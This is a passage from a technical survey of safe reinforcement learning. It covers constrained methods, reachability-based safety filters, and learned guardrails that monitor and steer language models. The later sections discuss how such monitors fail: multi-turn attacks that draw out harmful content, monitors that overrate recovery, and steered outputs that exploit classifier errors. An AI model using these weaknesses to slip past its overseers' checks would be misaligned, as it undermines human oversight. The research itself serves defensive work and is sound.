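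The likely reason is that the multiplier can rise but not fall, as in the hinge-cost version of Safe RLHF. Starting states where a violation is unavoidable keep raising it, and eventually the penalty outweighs the reward in every state. RESPO's multiplier can't fall either, but the factor 1 − p reduces how much these states raise it. Suppose a violation is unavoidable from half the starting states, where V_c = 10, and V_c = 0.1 in the rest. The ordinary multiplier then rises in proportion to the average cost, 5.05. If p is 0.95 in the first half and 0 in the second, RESPO's multiplier rises in proportion to the average of (1 − p)V_c, which is 0.3.

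Both methods limit the same cumulative cost to the same budget, so the improvement comes from treating doomed states separately, not from replacing a sum with a maximum.

### An independent test of RCRL

The RCRL column is a partial check by a second research group, and its results are much worse than the original ones. But the conditions differed. Ganai and colleagues used random policies and some random environments, whereas RCRL assumes that both are deterministic. Their h also gave no information about clearance, and their button task includes fast-moving obstacles. The rerun is good evidence that RCRL does not transfer easily to random settings, but not that the original experiments were wrong.

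They scored safety by total violations, which is close to what RESPO minimises. A policy with V_h ≤ 0 everywhere would have a total of zero, so this measure favours RESPO only among policies that violate the constraint. Where RCRL had many violations, it had also failed to meet its own constraint, V_h ≤ 0.

Another experiment replaced V_c with V_h but kept the estimate p. Reward stayed fairly high, but total violations became very large. This supports using summed cost outside the feasible set, although the worst-case version was again at a disadvantage because h did not measure clearance.

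The same problem affects a demonstration on the double integrator. Starting from an unrecoverable state, RESPO's agent left the permitted region and later returned to safety, while RCRL's did not return. The cost was 1 outside the permitted region and 0 inside, so V_h was 1 at every unrecoverable state and RCRL could not distinguish a brief violation from a permanent one. A margin that measures distance would at least have allowed the tie-breaking described earlier.

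Using a separate multiplier for each state may also cause problems. Ganai and colleagues tested Feasible Actor-Critic, which combines a zero cumulative budget with a multiplier network like RCRL's. On the Safety Gym tasks, its average multiplier grew to as much as nine times RESPO's single multiplier, and the agent earned little reward. A network that must output very large values in states where a violation is unavoidable may also raise its output in nearby safe states, just as errors in the learned value can spread from one state to others.

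RESPO can also rank constraints. In one test, two drones had to pass through a narrow tunnel one at a time. Avoiding the walls came first, keeping more than 0.5 metres apart came second, and staying within 0.8 metres for communication was a soft constraint with a budget. The objective multiplies every term except the wall constraint by the estimated chance of avoiding the walls, so the other terms count for less when a collision with the wall seems likely. RESPO's drones reached their goals without touching the walls, though they briefly came too close to each other. With RCRL and the two Lagrangian methods, which had no such ranking, the drones hit the walls.

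### The epigraph form

A third approach needs no multiplier. It turns the reward into a constraint too, by asking whether the agent can earn at least z without a violation. The worse of the two failures is

max{ V_h, z − total reward },

which is at most zero exactly when the agent stays safe and earns z. The best safe reward is the largest z for which some policy achieves this. Mathematicians call it the epigraph form, because the epigraph of a function is the region on or above its graph, and the usual version minimises a cost by searching for the lowest point of that region.

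For the three routes, the table shows the worse failure at different demands, with the robot taking the route where it is smallest.

| Demanded reward z | Route A | Route B | Route C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | −0.5 | −3 | C |
| 3 | +1 | −0.5 | 0 | B |
| 8 | +1 | 0 | +5 | B |
| 12 | +1 | +4 | +9 | A |

The robot can safely meet a demand of at most 8, and that demand leads it to choose route B, which no multiplier could select. The policy is cautious when the demand is modest and violates the constraint when the demand is too high.

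To learn this for longer tasks, the agent carries the remaining demand in its state. After a reward of r, the demand falls from z to z − r, if we leave out discounting. Whatever demand remains at the end is the shortfall. The combined value then satisfies the safety recursion on the larger state,

V(s, z) = max{ h(s), min over a of V(s', z − r) },

with V = max{h(s), z} at the end. An algorithm can train one policy for many values of z and search for the largest achievable one before each run. This is the remaining-budget idea again, applied to the task instead of the safety cost.

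*Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Ge and Fan, 2024) used this form for agents that must reach a target, avoid unsafe states and keep a total cost, such as energy, low. The largest cost reduction it reports over existing methods is 57%, which measures efficiency in the task, not safety.

The epigraph form is harder to use when the total reward is random, because an agent that tracks the remaining demand must meet it in every run, which is stricter than earning z on average. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* describes epigraph methods as suited to deterministic problems.

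### Capping reward by safety

*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) combines reward and safety in a single value. The idea is to count future reward only up to a limit that depends on the agent's worst future clearance. In the sign convention used here, and leaving out chance and disturbances, the joint value of an action is

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) min{ r, −K h(s) } + γ min{ r + V(s'), −K V_h(s, a) }.

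V(s') is the best joint value in the next state, V_h(s, a) is the discounted worst-case value of taking action a and then following the current policy, and K is a positive scaling factor. Rewards are never negative. When γ is close to 1, the second minimum dominates, so a route's score is roughly the smaller of its reward and K times its clearance.

| Route | Reward | Clearance | Score at K = 1 | Score at K = 10 | Score at K = 20 |
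|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | −1 | −1 | −10 | −20 |
| B | 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Route A has a negative score for every K, so the robot never chooses it. If K is below 6, the cap makes the robot too cautious and it takes C. It takes B once K exceeds 6, and the cap stops affecting B's score at K = 16.

The algorithm learns the safety value of the current policy faster than the joint value, which determines the policy. The different speeds are necessary because a tiny change in the joint value can switch the best action and abruptly change the safety value. Each update is a contraction if the other value stays fixed, but the paper's proof doesn't show that the combined update is a contraction.

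For finitely many states and actions, the paper proves two main results. Once the joint values correspond to a safe policy, the idealised learning process never makes the policy unsafe again. And if K is large enough, the policy converges to the best reward that any safe policy can earn. A sufficient value is

K = (2 − γ) R / ((1 − γ) δ),

where R is the largest reward per step and δ is the smallest clearance, in terms of the discounted safety value, that the safe policies have anywhere in the kernel. With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1, K must be 1,010.

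In many tasks δ is zero. A car that has stopped exactly on the line is in the kernel but has no clearance, so no finite K is enough. The paper covers this case with a weaker result, which compares the joint policy with the best policy that keeps a small extra clearance (0.1 at K = 1,010). The joint policy loses at most as much reward as that policy loses by keeping the clearance.

Both main results depend on further conditions. The result on convergence to the best safe reward assumes that learning ends up close to a safe set of values, and the theorem does not show that training gets there from an arbitrary start. The paper also assumes that the discounted safety value correctly identifies every action that leaves the kernel. This assumption fails for the braking car at γ = 0.99. If the car is 25 metres from the line and coasts at 20 m/s for a tenth of a second, it ends up 23 metres away.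 Full braking then overshoots the line by 2 metres, but the discounted value still classifies the state as safe.

### Results against zero-budget baselines

JointSAC, the neural-network version of this method, trains the agent against an opponent that disturbs it. The experiments cover 11 simulated robot tasks, eight of them with speed limits. Each method had five training runs, and each trained policy had 300 test episodes. The cumulative-cost methods had a cost budget of zero, so they faced the same safety requirement as JointSAC. The table compares JointSAC with PPO-Lag and SAC-Lag, two Lagrangian methods built on different learning algorithms. Each cell gives average reward and then average cost per episode.

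| Task | JointSAC | PPO-Lag | SAC-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,267 / 0.03 | 1,074 / 0.97 | 755 / 0.40 |
| Inverted pendulum | 999 / 0.00 | 506 / 0.60 | 1,000 / 0.00 |
| Walker | 2,870 / 0.00 | 3,963 / 0.25 | 701 / 0.27 |
| Ant, speed limit v0 | 941 / 0.00 | 113 / 0.89 | 1,252 / 0.12 |
| Ant, speed limit v1 | 941 / 0.00 | 63 / 1.03 | 582 / 0.97 |
| Cheetah, speed limit v0 | 1,783 / 0.00 | 2,214 / 152.87 | 2,256 / 0.15 |
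| Cheetah, speed limit v1 | 2,238 / 0.00 | 2,296 / 0.36 | 1,687 / 0.47 |
| Hopper, speed limit v0 | 1,056 / 0.00 | 1,016 / 1.38 | 1,046 / 17.06 |
| Hopper, speed limit v1 | 1,329 / 0.02 | 1,274 / 4.11 | 1,027 / 0.00 |
| Walker, speed limit v0 | 1,842 / 0.01 | 1,583 / 1.56 | 462 / 0.76 |
| Walker, speed limit v1 | 2,057 / 0.02 | 1,178 / 1.52 | 433 / 0.60 |

JointSAC earned the most reward in six of the 11 tasks. In each of the other five, at least one Lagrangian method earned more, but with a higher cost, except in the pendulum task, where SAC-Lag also had no cost. JointSAC's average cost never exceeded 0.03, which is close to zero but does not meet the theory's standard of strict safety. According to the paper, neural networks break that guarantee. If each unsafe hopper episode had a cost of 1, an average of 0.03 would mean about 45 unsafe episodes out of 1,500.

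A third cumulative-cost method, projection-based constrained policy optimization, earned less reward than JointSAC in every task. On the ant tasks, its average reward was negative because the robot walked backwards. A policy that switches to a safety controller near the boundary also had low costs, but it earned less reward than JointSAC in every task except the pendulum.

One bad run can dominate an average over five. PPO-Lag's average cost on the cheetah task is 152.87, with a standard deviation of 341. One run with a cost of about 760 and four with almost none would give nearly the same average and standard deviation. The cheetah result is therefore better evidence that PPO-Lag is unreliable than that it usually breaks the speed limit badly.

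JointSAC trains against an opponent so that its policy can handle the worst disturbance, whereas standard Lagrangian methods optimise averages and have no model of an opponent. Part of JointSAC's advantage may therefore come from adversarial training rather than its worst-case constraint. Training a Lagrangian method against the same opponent would separate the two effects. The scores are again total costs, so they do not measure the size of the worst violation.

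The Lagrangian methods still earned reward on these tasks with a zero budget, unlike in the tests by Ganai and colleagues. This may be because a robot can obey a speed limit from the start of an episode and so avoid all cost. In Safety Gym, moving obstacles and random actions may make some cost unavoidable, in which case the multiplier keeps rising. A zero budget is the right comparison for a constraint of V_h ≤ 0, but how much it handicaps a Lagrangian method depends on the task.

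The scale K also needs tuning by hand. The paper recommends making it as large as possible without causing numerical instability in training. A designer who switches from a cost budget to JointSAC still has to choose a number, but K mainly affects the reward, while a budget directly permits violations.

### Violations during training

All these guarantees apply only to the finished policy. During training, an agent under a worst-case constraint may be less safe than one under a cost budget. Yu and colleagues report that RCRL has more violations early in training because it explores the boundary of the feasible set instead of staying well inside it. Ganai and colleagues leave limiting violations during training to future work.

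Some violations during training are hard to avoid. An agent that knows nothing about its environment finds out which states make a violation inevitable by visiting them and then violating the constraint. In simulation, this only takes time. On a real robot, the designer needs a model, a backup controller or previously collected data.

Offline methods learn from recorded data, so training causes no new violations. Wang and Zhang's MoViL is one such method. However, the recordings must contain enough information about the safety boundary, and a policy that leaves the recorded situations may encounter dangers the data doesn't cover.

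Several recent offline methods pair an estimate of the feasible set with a diffusion policy, which produces an action by starting from random noise and refining it over several steps. Unlike the usual policy networks, this policy can represent two separate good actions, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. Li and colleagues' Safe Score Matching also uses diffusion policies, but learns by acting in the environment.

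The refinement steps add a delay each time the robot acts. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* notes that compressing an offline diffusion policy into a faster one can remove this delay but weakens the strict safety guarantee.

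## Blocking unsafe actions at run time

The methods in the previous section build safety into the policy during training. A safety filter leaves the policy alone and checks each of its actions at run time, so one filter can guard a trained network or a hand-written controller. According to Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, a filter consists of a monitor that judges the proposed action, a fallback policy and a rule for stepping in. The optimal worst-case value V_h* can supply all three. In a deterministic system, each time step works as follows:

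1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The filter computes V_h*(s') for the state s' that the action leads to.
3. If this value is at most −ε, where ε ≥ 0 is a margin for error, the action goes ahead.
4. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the action with the smallest V_h*(s').

Suppose the task policy in the braking-car example never brakes. The car starts 40 metres from the line at 20 m/s, the filter acts every half-second, and ε = 0. The value is v²/16 − D, as before.

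| Time (s) | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) | V_h* after half a second without braking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 20 | 40 | −5 | no braking |
| 0.5 | 20 | 30 | +5 | full braking |
| 1.0 | 16 | 21 | +3 | full braking |
| 1.5 | 12 | 14 | +1 | full braking |
| 2.0 | 8 | 9 | −1 | no braking |
| 2.5 | 8 | 5 | +3 | full braking |
| 3.0 | 4 | 2 | +1 | full braking |

The car stops 1 metre short of the line, although its task policy would have driven straight across.

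### Why an exact value is enough

The fallback action, which gives the smallest next value, never raises V_h*, so it is safe from any state with V_h* ≤ 0. Whether the filter passes the proposed action or replaces it, the next state also has a value of at most zero, so the constraint holds at every step.

This result holds for any task policy, provided only that the system starts in the viability kernel. It also holds for a positive ε, which keeps the system in the smaller set where V_h* ≤ −ε if it starts there. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) proves a similar result for temporal logic, which can express rules about order and timing as well as simple avoidance.

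With ε = 0, the filter blocks only actions that lead out of the kernel. Control theorists call such a filter "least restrictive."

That describes only when the filter steps in, and the filter can still brake harder than necessary. At 0.5 seconds, braking at just over 3.8 m/s² would have kept the car in the kernel, but the fallback brakes at 8 m/s². The filter then releases the brake at 2 seconds and applies it again at 2.5 seconds. Wang and colleagues warn that switching can make a robot move erratically when its task policy keeps pushing towards the boundary. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* makes the same criticism, which is one reason it trains reward and safety jointly.

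Filters based on control barrier functions search for the action closest to the proposed one that still meets the safety condition. A filter can also blend the proposed action with another. The car filter in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) computes how much room would remain if the car started braking now. If that room is below a threshold, the filter mixes the policy's command with a braking command in a fixed ratio. Raising the threshold, braking harder or giving braking a larger share of the mix never leaves the car with less room.

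### What an error in the value does

Suppose a network's estimate of V_h* may be wrong by up to half a metre in either direction. With ε = 0.5, every proposal that passes the filter is safe. But the filter also uses the estimate to pick its fallback action. If the estimate is half a metre too high for the best action and half a metre too low for a worse one, the filter can pick an action up to a metre worse than the best.

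The fallback can then lose up to 1 metre of clearance per step, so a car with 3 metres to spare could leave the kernel after four steps. This is the worst case, but a network's errors in neighbouring states are often similar, so they may not cancel out.

Discounting adds an error that a fixed margin can't fully correct. With 0.1-second steps and γ = 0.99, the car counts as safe under Fisac and colleagues' recursion from 22.9 metres at 20 m/s, although it needs 25 metres to stop. A margin of ε = 2.1 corrects this error. At 30 m/s, where the car needs 56.25 metres, the same margin still accepts distances up to 4.6 metres too short.

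Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, point out that learning errors can overstate safety as easily as understate it, so a network can rate unsafe states as safe, without warning, when obstacles are arranged in a rare way. Their design aims to make the remaining errors understate safety. They also cap the clearance that h can register, so obstacles beyond a known distance cannot affect the value and the network needs only a small window around the robot as input.

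Another remedy is to check a plan instead of trusting the value. In *Learning Predictive Safety Filter via Decomposition of Robust Invariant Set* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023), a learned policy only proposes a trajectory, and an optimiser checks whether the system can stay safe under every disturbance within the bounds and reach a region where a known controller can take over. This restores the guarantee, but it requires a model of the system and an optimisation at run time, and the paper demonstrates it on only one numerical example.

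### Safety critics with a cutoff

Recovery RL, which Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses a safety critic, a network that estimates the discounted probability that an action will lead to a future violation. If the estimate for a proposed action exceeds a cutoff, a separate recovery policy takes over. A critic that estimates the discounted cumulative cost V_c can trigger the recovery policy in the same way.

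Such a critic also ranks actions, and discounting can distort its decisions less than those of Fisac and colleagues' recursion. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and brakes fully after the proposed action, with 0.1-second steps and γ = 0.9. An exact critic with a cutoff of 0.1 wrongly accepts only distances between about 24.4 and 25 metres, whereas the recursion accepts any distance from 11.7 metres up.

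A filter that blocks actions whose estimated risk exceeds a cutoff needs that cutoff to be above zero. In a random environment, hardly any action has exactly zero risk, and a network rarely outputs exactly zero even when the true risk is zero. But the small risks permitted at each step add up. If the filter allows a 1% risk of failure at each of 100 independent steps, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Keeping the total to 1% would require a limit of about 0.01% per step.

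This happens if the critic's score assumes that the recovery policy takes over after the proposed action. Each action then scores 1%, however many similar ones follow. An undiscounted critic that accounted for the task policy's later actions would score the first action at 63% and block it. With discounting, even that critic can allow the action. At γ = 0.9, a constant 1% risk per step scores only 0.083, which is below a cutoff of 0.1.

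Conversations with a language model pose the same problem. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) considers attacks that try to draw out harmful content over several turns. If a certificate guarantees safety with probability p in each turn, multiplying these probabilities gives a lower bound of only p^k on the chance of staying safe for k turns. For p = 0.99, the bound is 90% after ten turns and 37% after 100. The paper derives tighter bounds by grouping similar conversation states and certifying the transitions between groups separately.

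An exact worst-case filter avoids this accumulation if its value accounts for every possible disturbance, but a learned filter may not. If a learned filter has an independent 1% chance at each step of allowing an action that takes the system out of the kernel, the chance of at least one such mistake in 100 steps is again 63%.

### Filters that work from camera images

A robot with cameras doesn't receive its exact distance from each obstacle, so latent safety filters work on a compressed description of the images, called the latent state. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes the usual approach. Researchers train a classifier on images labelled as failures and use its output as the margin. They then learn the safety value inside a world model, a network that predicts how the latent state will change.

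*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) also gives the filter a written constraint, such as an instruction to avoid the milk box, so one network can enforce different constraints without retraining. An existing robot model converts two camera views, the constraint and the robot's joint readings into 2,048 numbers. The value network learns from these numbers using Fisac and colleagues' discounted recursion.

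Training takes place in simulation, where h is computed from the true distance to the named object. When a proposed action fails the check, the filter samples several alternatives and picks the passing one closest to the original action.

Each filter was tested on 50 simulated scenes per task, with a task controller that ignores the constraint. In one task the robot arm moves a block to a goal, and in another it wipes dirt off a surface. Success in the wiping task is the average share of dirt removed.

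| Task | Filter input | Success | Episodes with a collision | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block | no filter | 100% | 76% | none |
| Moving a block | exact positions | 60% | 46% | 8.8% |
| Moving a block | camera images | 40% | 46% | 18.4% |
| Wiping | no filter | 62% | 84% | none |
| Wiping | exact positions | 8.6% | 48% | 19.4% |
| Wiping | camera images | 6.4% | 72% | 12.5% |

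These filters fall far short of the guarantee. In the block task, the collision rate was the same whether the filter used exact positions or camera images, so poor vision cannot be the main cause. The cause may be the learned value, its discounting or the sampling of alternative actions. In the wiping task, the camera filter reduced the number of scenes with a collision from 42 to 36, but the arm wiped so little that keeping it still would have avoided every collision with almost no loss of wiping.

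Using a separate filter for each object worked better in the wiping task, with collision rates of 18% with exact positions and 58% with images. In the block task, it led to slightly more collisions than the shared filter.

A third task required the arm to stack coloured blocks in a given order, but its controller always reached for the nearest block, which was the wrong one at the start. With three blocks, the camera filter overrode the controller on 32% of steps, and the arm picked the correct blocks in 80% of scenes and completed the stack in 52%. With four blocks, the filter chose most of the actions, overriding the controller on 69% of steps. The arm picked correctly in 64% of scenes but never completed the stack.

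The researchers also tested whether the filter responds to the constraint's wording or avoids every object. When the controller drove towards an object, the arm touched it in 74% of runs if the constraint did not mention the object and 26% if it did. For objects absent from the filter's training, the rates were 60% and 52%, so naming the object made little difference.

In *CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026), the researchers trained a single image-based filter on four two-armed robots and tested it on a fifth. The filter reduced collisions on the fifth robot without further training, and training on four robots transferred better than training on one.

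Distance is a natural margin for avoiding a box, but not for avoiding a spill or an unstable stack. Tabbara and colleagues therefore tested whether 11 vision-language models, which answer questions about images, could recognise failures, using 250 images with a failure and 250 without. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 had the highest overall accuracy, detecting 56% of the failures and correctly labelling 95% of the other images safe. Several models labelled almost every image safe. A filter trained on such labels would classify many failures as safe, so the researchers kept the true distances.

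### Reachability values for language models

*Human-AI Safety* (2024) sketched an ideal filter for interactions between people and AI systems, and two later papers built working versions for language models. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) filters the actions of language model agents, such as steering a simulated car or editing a shopping cart. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) filters the text itself as the model produces it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

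| Part | Driving agent | Shopping agent | Text generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | text describing the car's position and surroundings | text of the web page | the model's internal representation of the latest token |
| Action | answer to a multiple-choice steering question | change to the cart | small change to that representation |
| Margin h | minus the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge | cart total minus budget | estimated probability that the text is offensive, minus 0.5 |

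Pandya and colleagues used the recursion from Fisac and colleagues to train a small language model as both monitor and fallback. When the model chose every steering action itself, the car reached its goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A version that received the exact state instead of text succeeded in 85.2% of runs. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the best of the models without special training, succeeded in 39.5%.

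However, when the monitor's own fallback failed after an action, the monitor had rated that action safe 44% of the time. Pandya and colleagues conclude that the monitor overestimates the fallback's ability to recover. Discounting also pushes the value toward overestimating recovery, but the experiment does not isolate the cause of the error.

They compared it with a monitor based on Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. They retrained that monitor to predict whether the next action would immediately cause a failure, so in effect it checked only h, one step ahead. Its warnings came too late, and the car's success rate did not improve substantially even with a recovery policy that was good on its own.

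The shopping agent had to bring a cart's total under $50 by removing at most five items. An agent that starts by removing a cheap item may run out of removals while the cart is still over budget. The trained guardrail succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, the same number as GPT-4o, while the model it was built from succeeded with five. Eight carts are too few to say much about the guardrail's reliability.

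In another test, the guardrail gave written advice to a language model simulating a human driver. It did so only when it judged the driver's intended action unsafe, which was on 62% of steps. Safe arrivals rose from 44.9% to 64.2% of runs, and failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. With a driver who heeded only urgent advice, failures fell from 67.8% to 57.1%. The guardrail's prompt included the correct steering action, so the test mainly measures how well its advice persuades the driver rather than its ability to work out the correct action.

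Karnik and Bansal's filter estimates whether the text will become offensive if the model continues on its own. When the estimate crosses a threshold, the filter tries small random changes to the model's internal representation and keeps the one with the best predicted outcome.

Their value is therefore that of the unassisted model's policy, not the optimal value V_h*. A positive value means that offensive text is coming. That text may be avoidable, but the permitted changes are not guaranteed to prevent it. The state is also incomplete, because the next token depends on all the preceding text and the researchers keep only one layer's representation of the latest token so that the state has a fixed size.

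For Llama 2 7B, the monitor detected 98.5% of responses that became offensive and cleared 75% of the others. If one response in seven is offensive, which is roughly this model's rate on one of the test sets, about three in five alarms would be false. On average, the warnings came seven to ten tokens before the offensive text.

The researchers then steered five models on prompts that had originally produced offensive responses. Depending on the model, 54% to 85% of the new responses were inoffensive, compared with 30% to 48% for the better of two earlier control-based methods. The steered responses were less closely related to their prompts. In one case, steering replaced a description of sexual violence with an invitation to imagine being a snowstorm.

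### Can a learned harm score serve as the margin?

Any score that is positive for harmful text and negative for harmless text can replace h in the recursion, but the guarantee then covers only what the score measures. Even if V_h is exact, V_h ≤ 0 means only that the classifier never rates the text offensive, so other kinds of harm, such as polite misinformation, may not be blocked.

Karnik and Bansal also used the same classifier for training and for evaluating the steered responses, so their safety rates may partly reflect responses that exploit the classifier's mistakes. In Safe RLHF, a separate judge, GPT-4, rated far fewer responses safe than the cost model used in training did.

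Another weakness is that a classifier's score doesn't scale with the severity of the harm. A distance of 5 metres is five times a distance of 1 metre, but a classifier's probability measures only its confidence. The classifier may give an obvious mild insult a higher score than a veiled threat, and a filter choosing between those two continuations would then select the threat.

A maximum is also sensitive to single errors. If a classifier wrongly flagged 0.5% of partial responses, independently at each token, 39% of harmless 100-token responses would have a positive V_h. Real errors are not independent, because each partial response contains the previous one, but Karnik and Bansal's results are consistent with this concern. A monitor trained only on the score of the finished response correctly cleared 84% of inoffensive responses, compared with 75% for a monitor trained on the worst score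 along the way. The worst-score monitor detected slightly more offensive responses and usually gave earlier warnings.

Pandya and colleagues measure outcomes, such as distance in metres or money spent, instead of using harm scores. This gives h a clear meaning, but training needs a simulator that reports those outcomes reliably. They acknowledge that many agent tasks don't have one yet.
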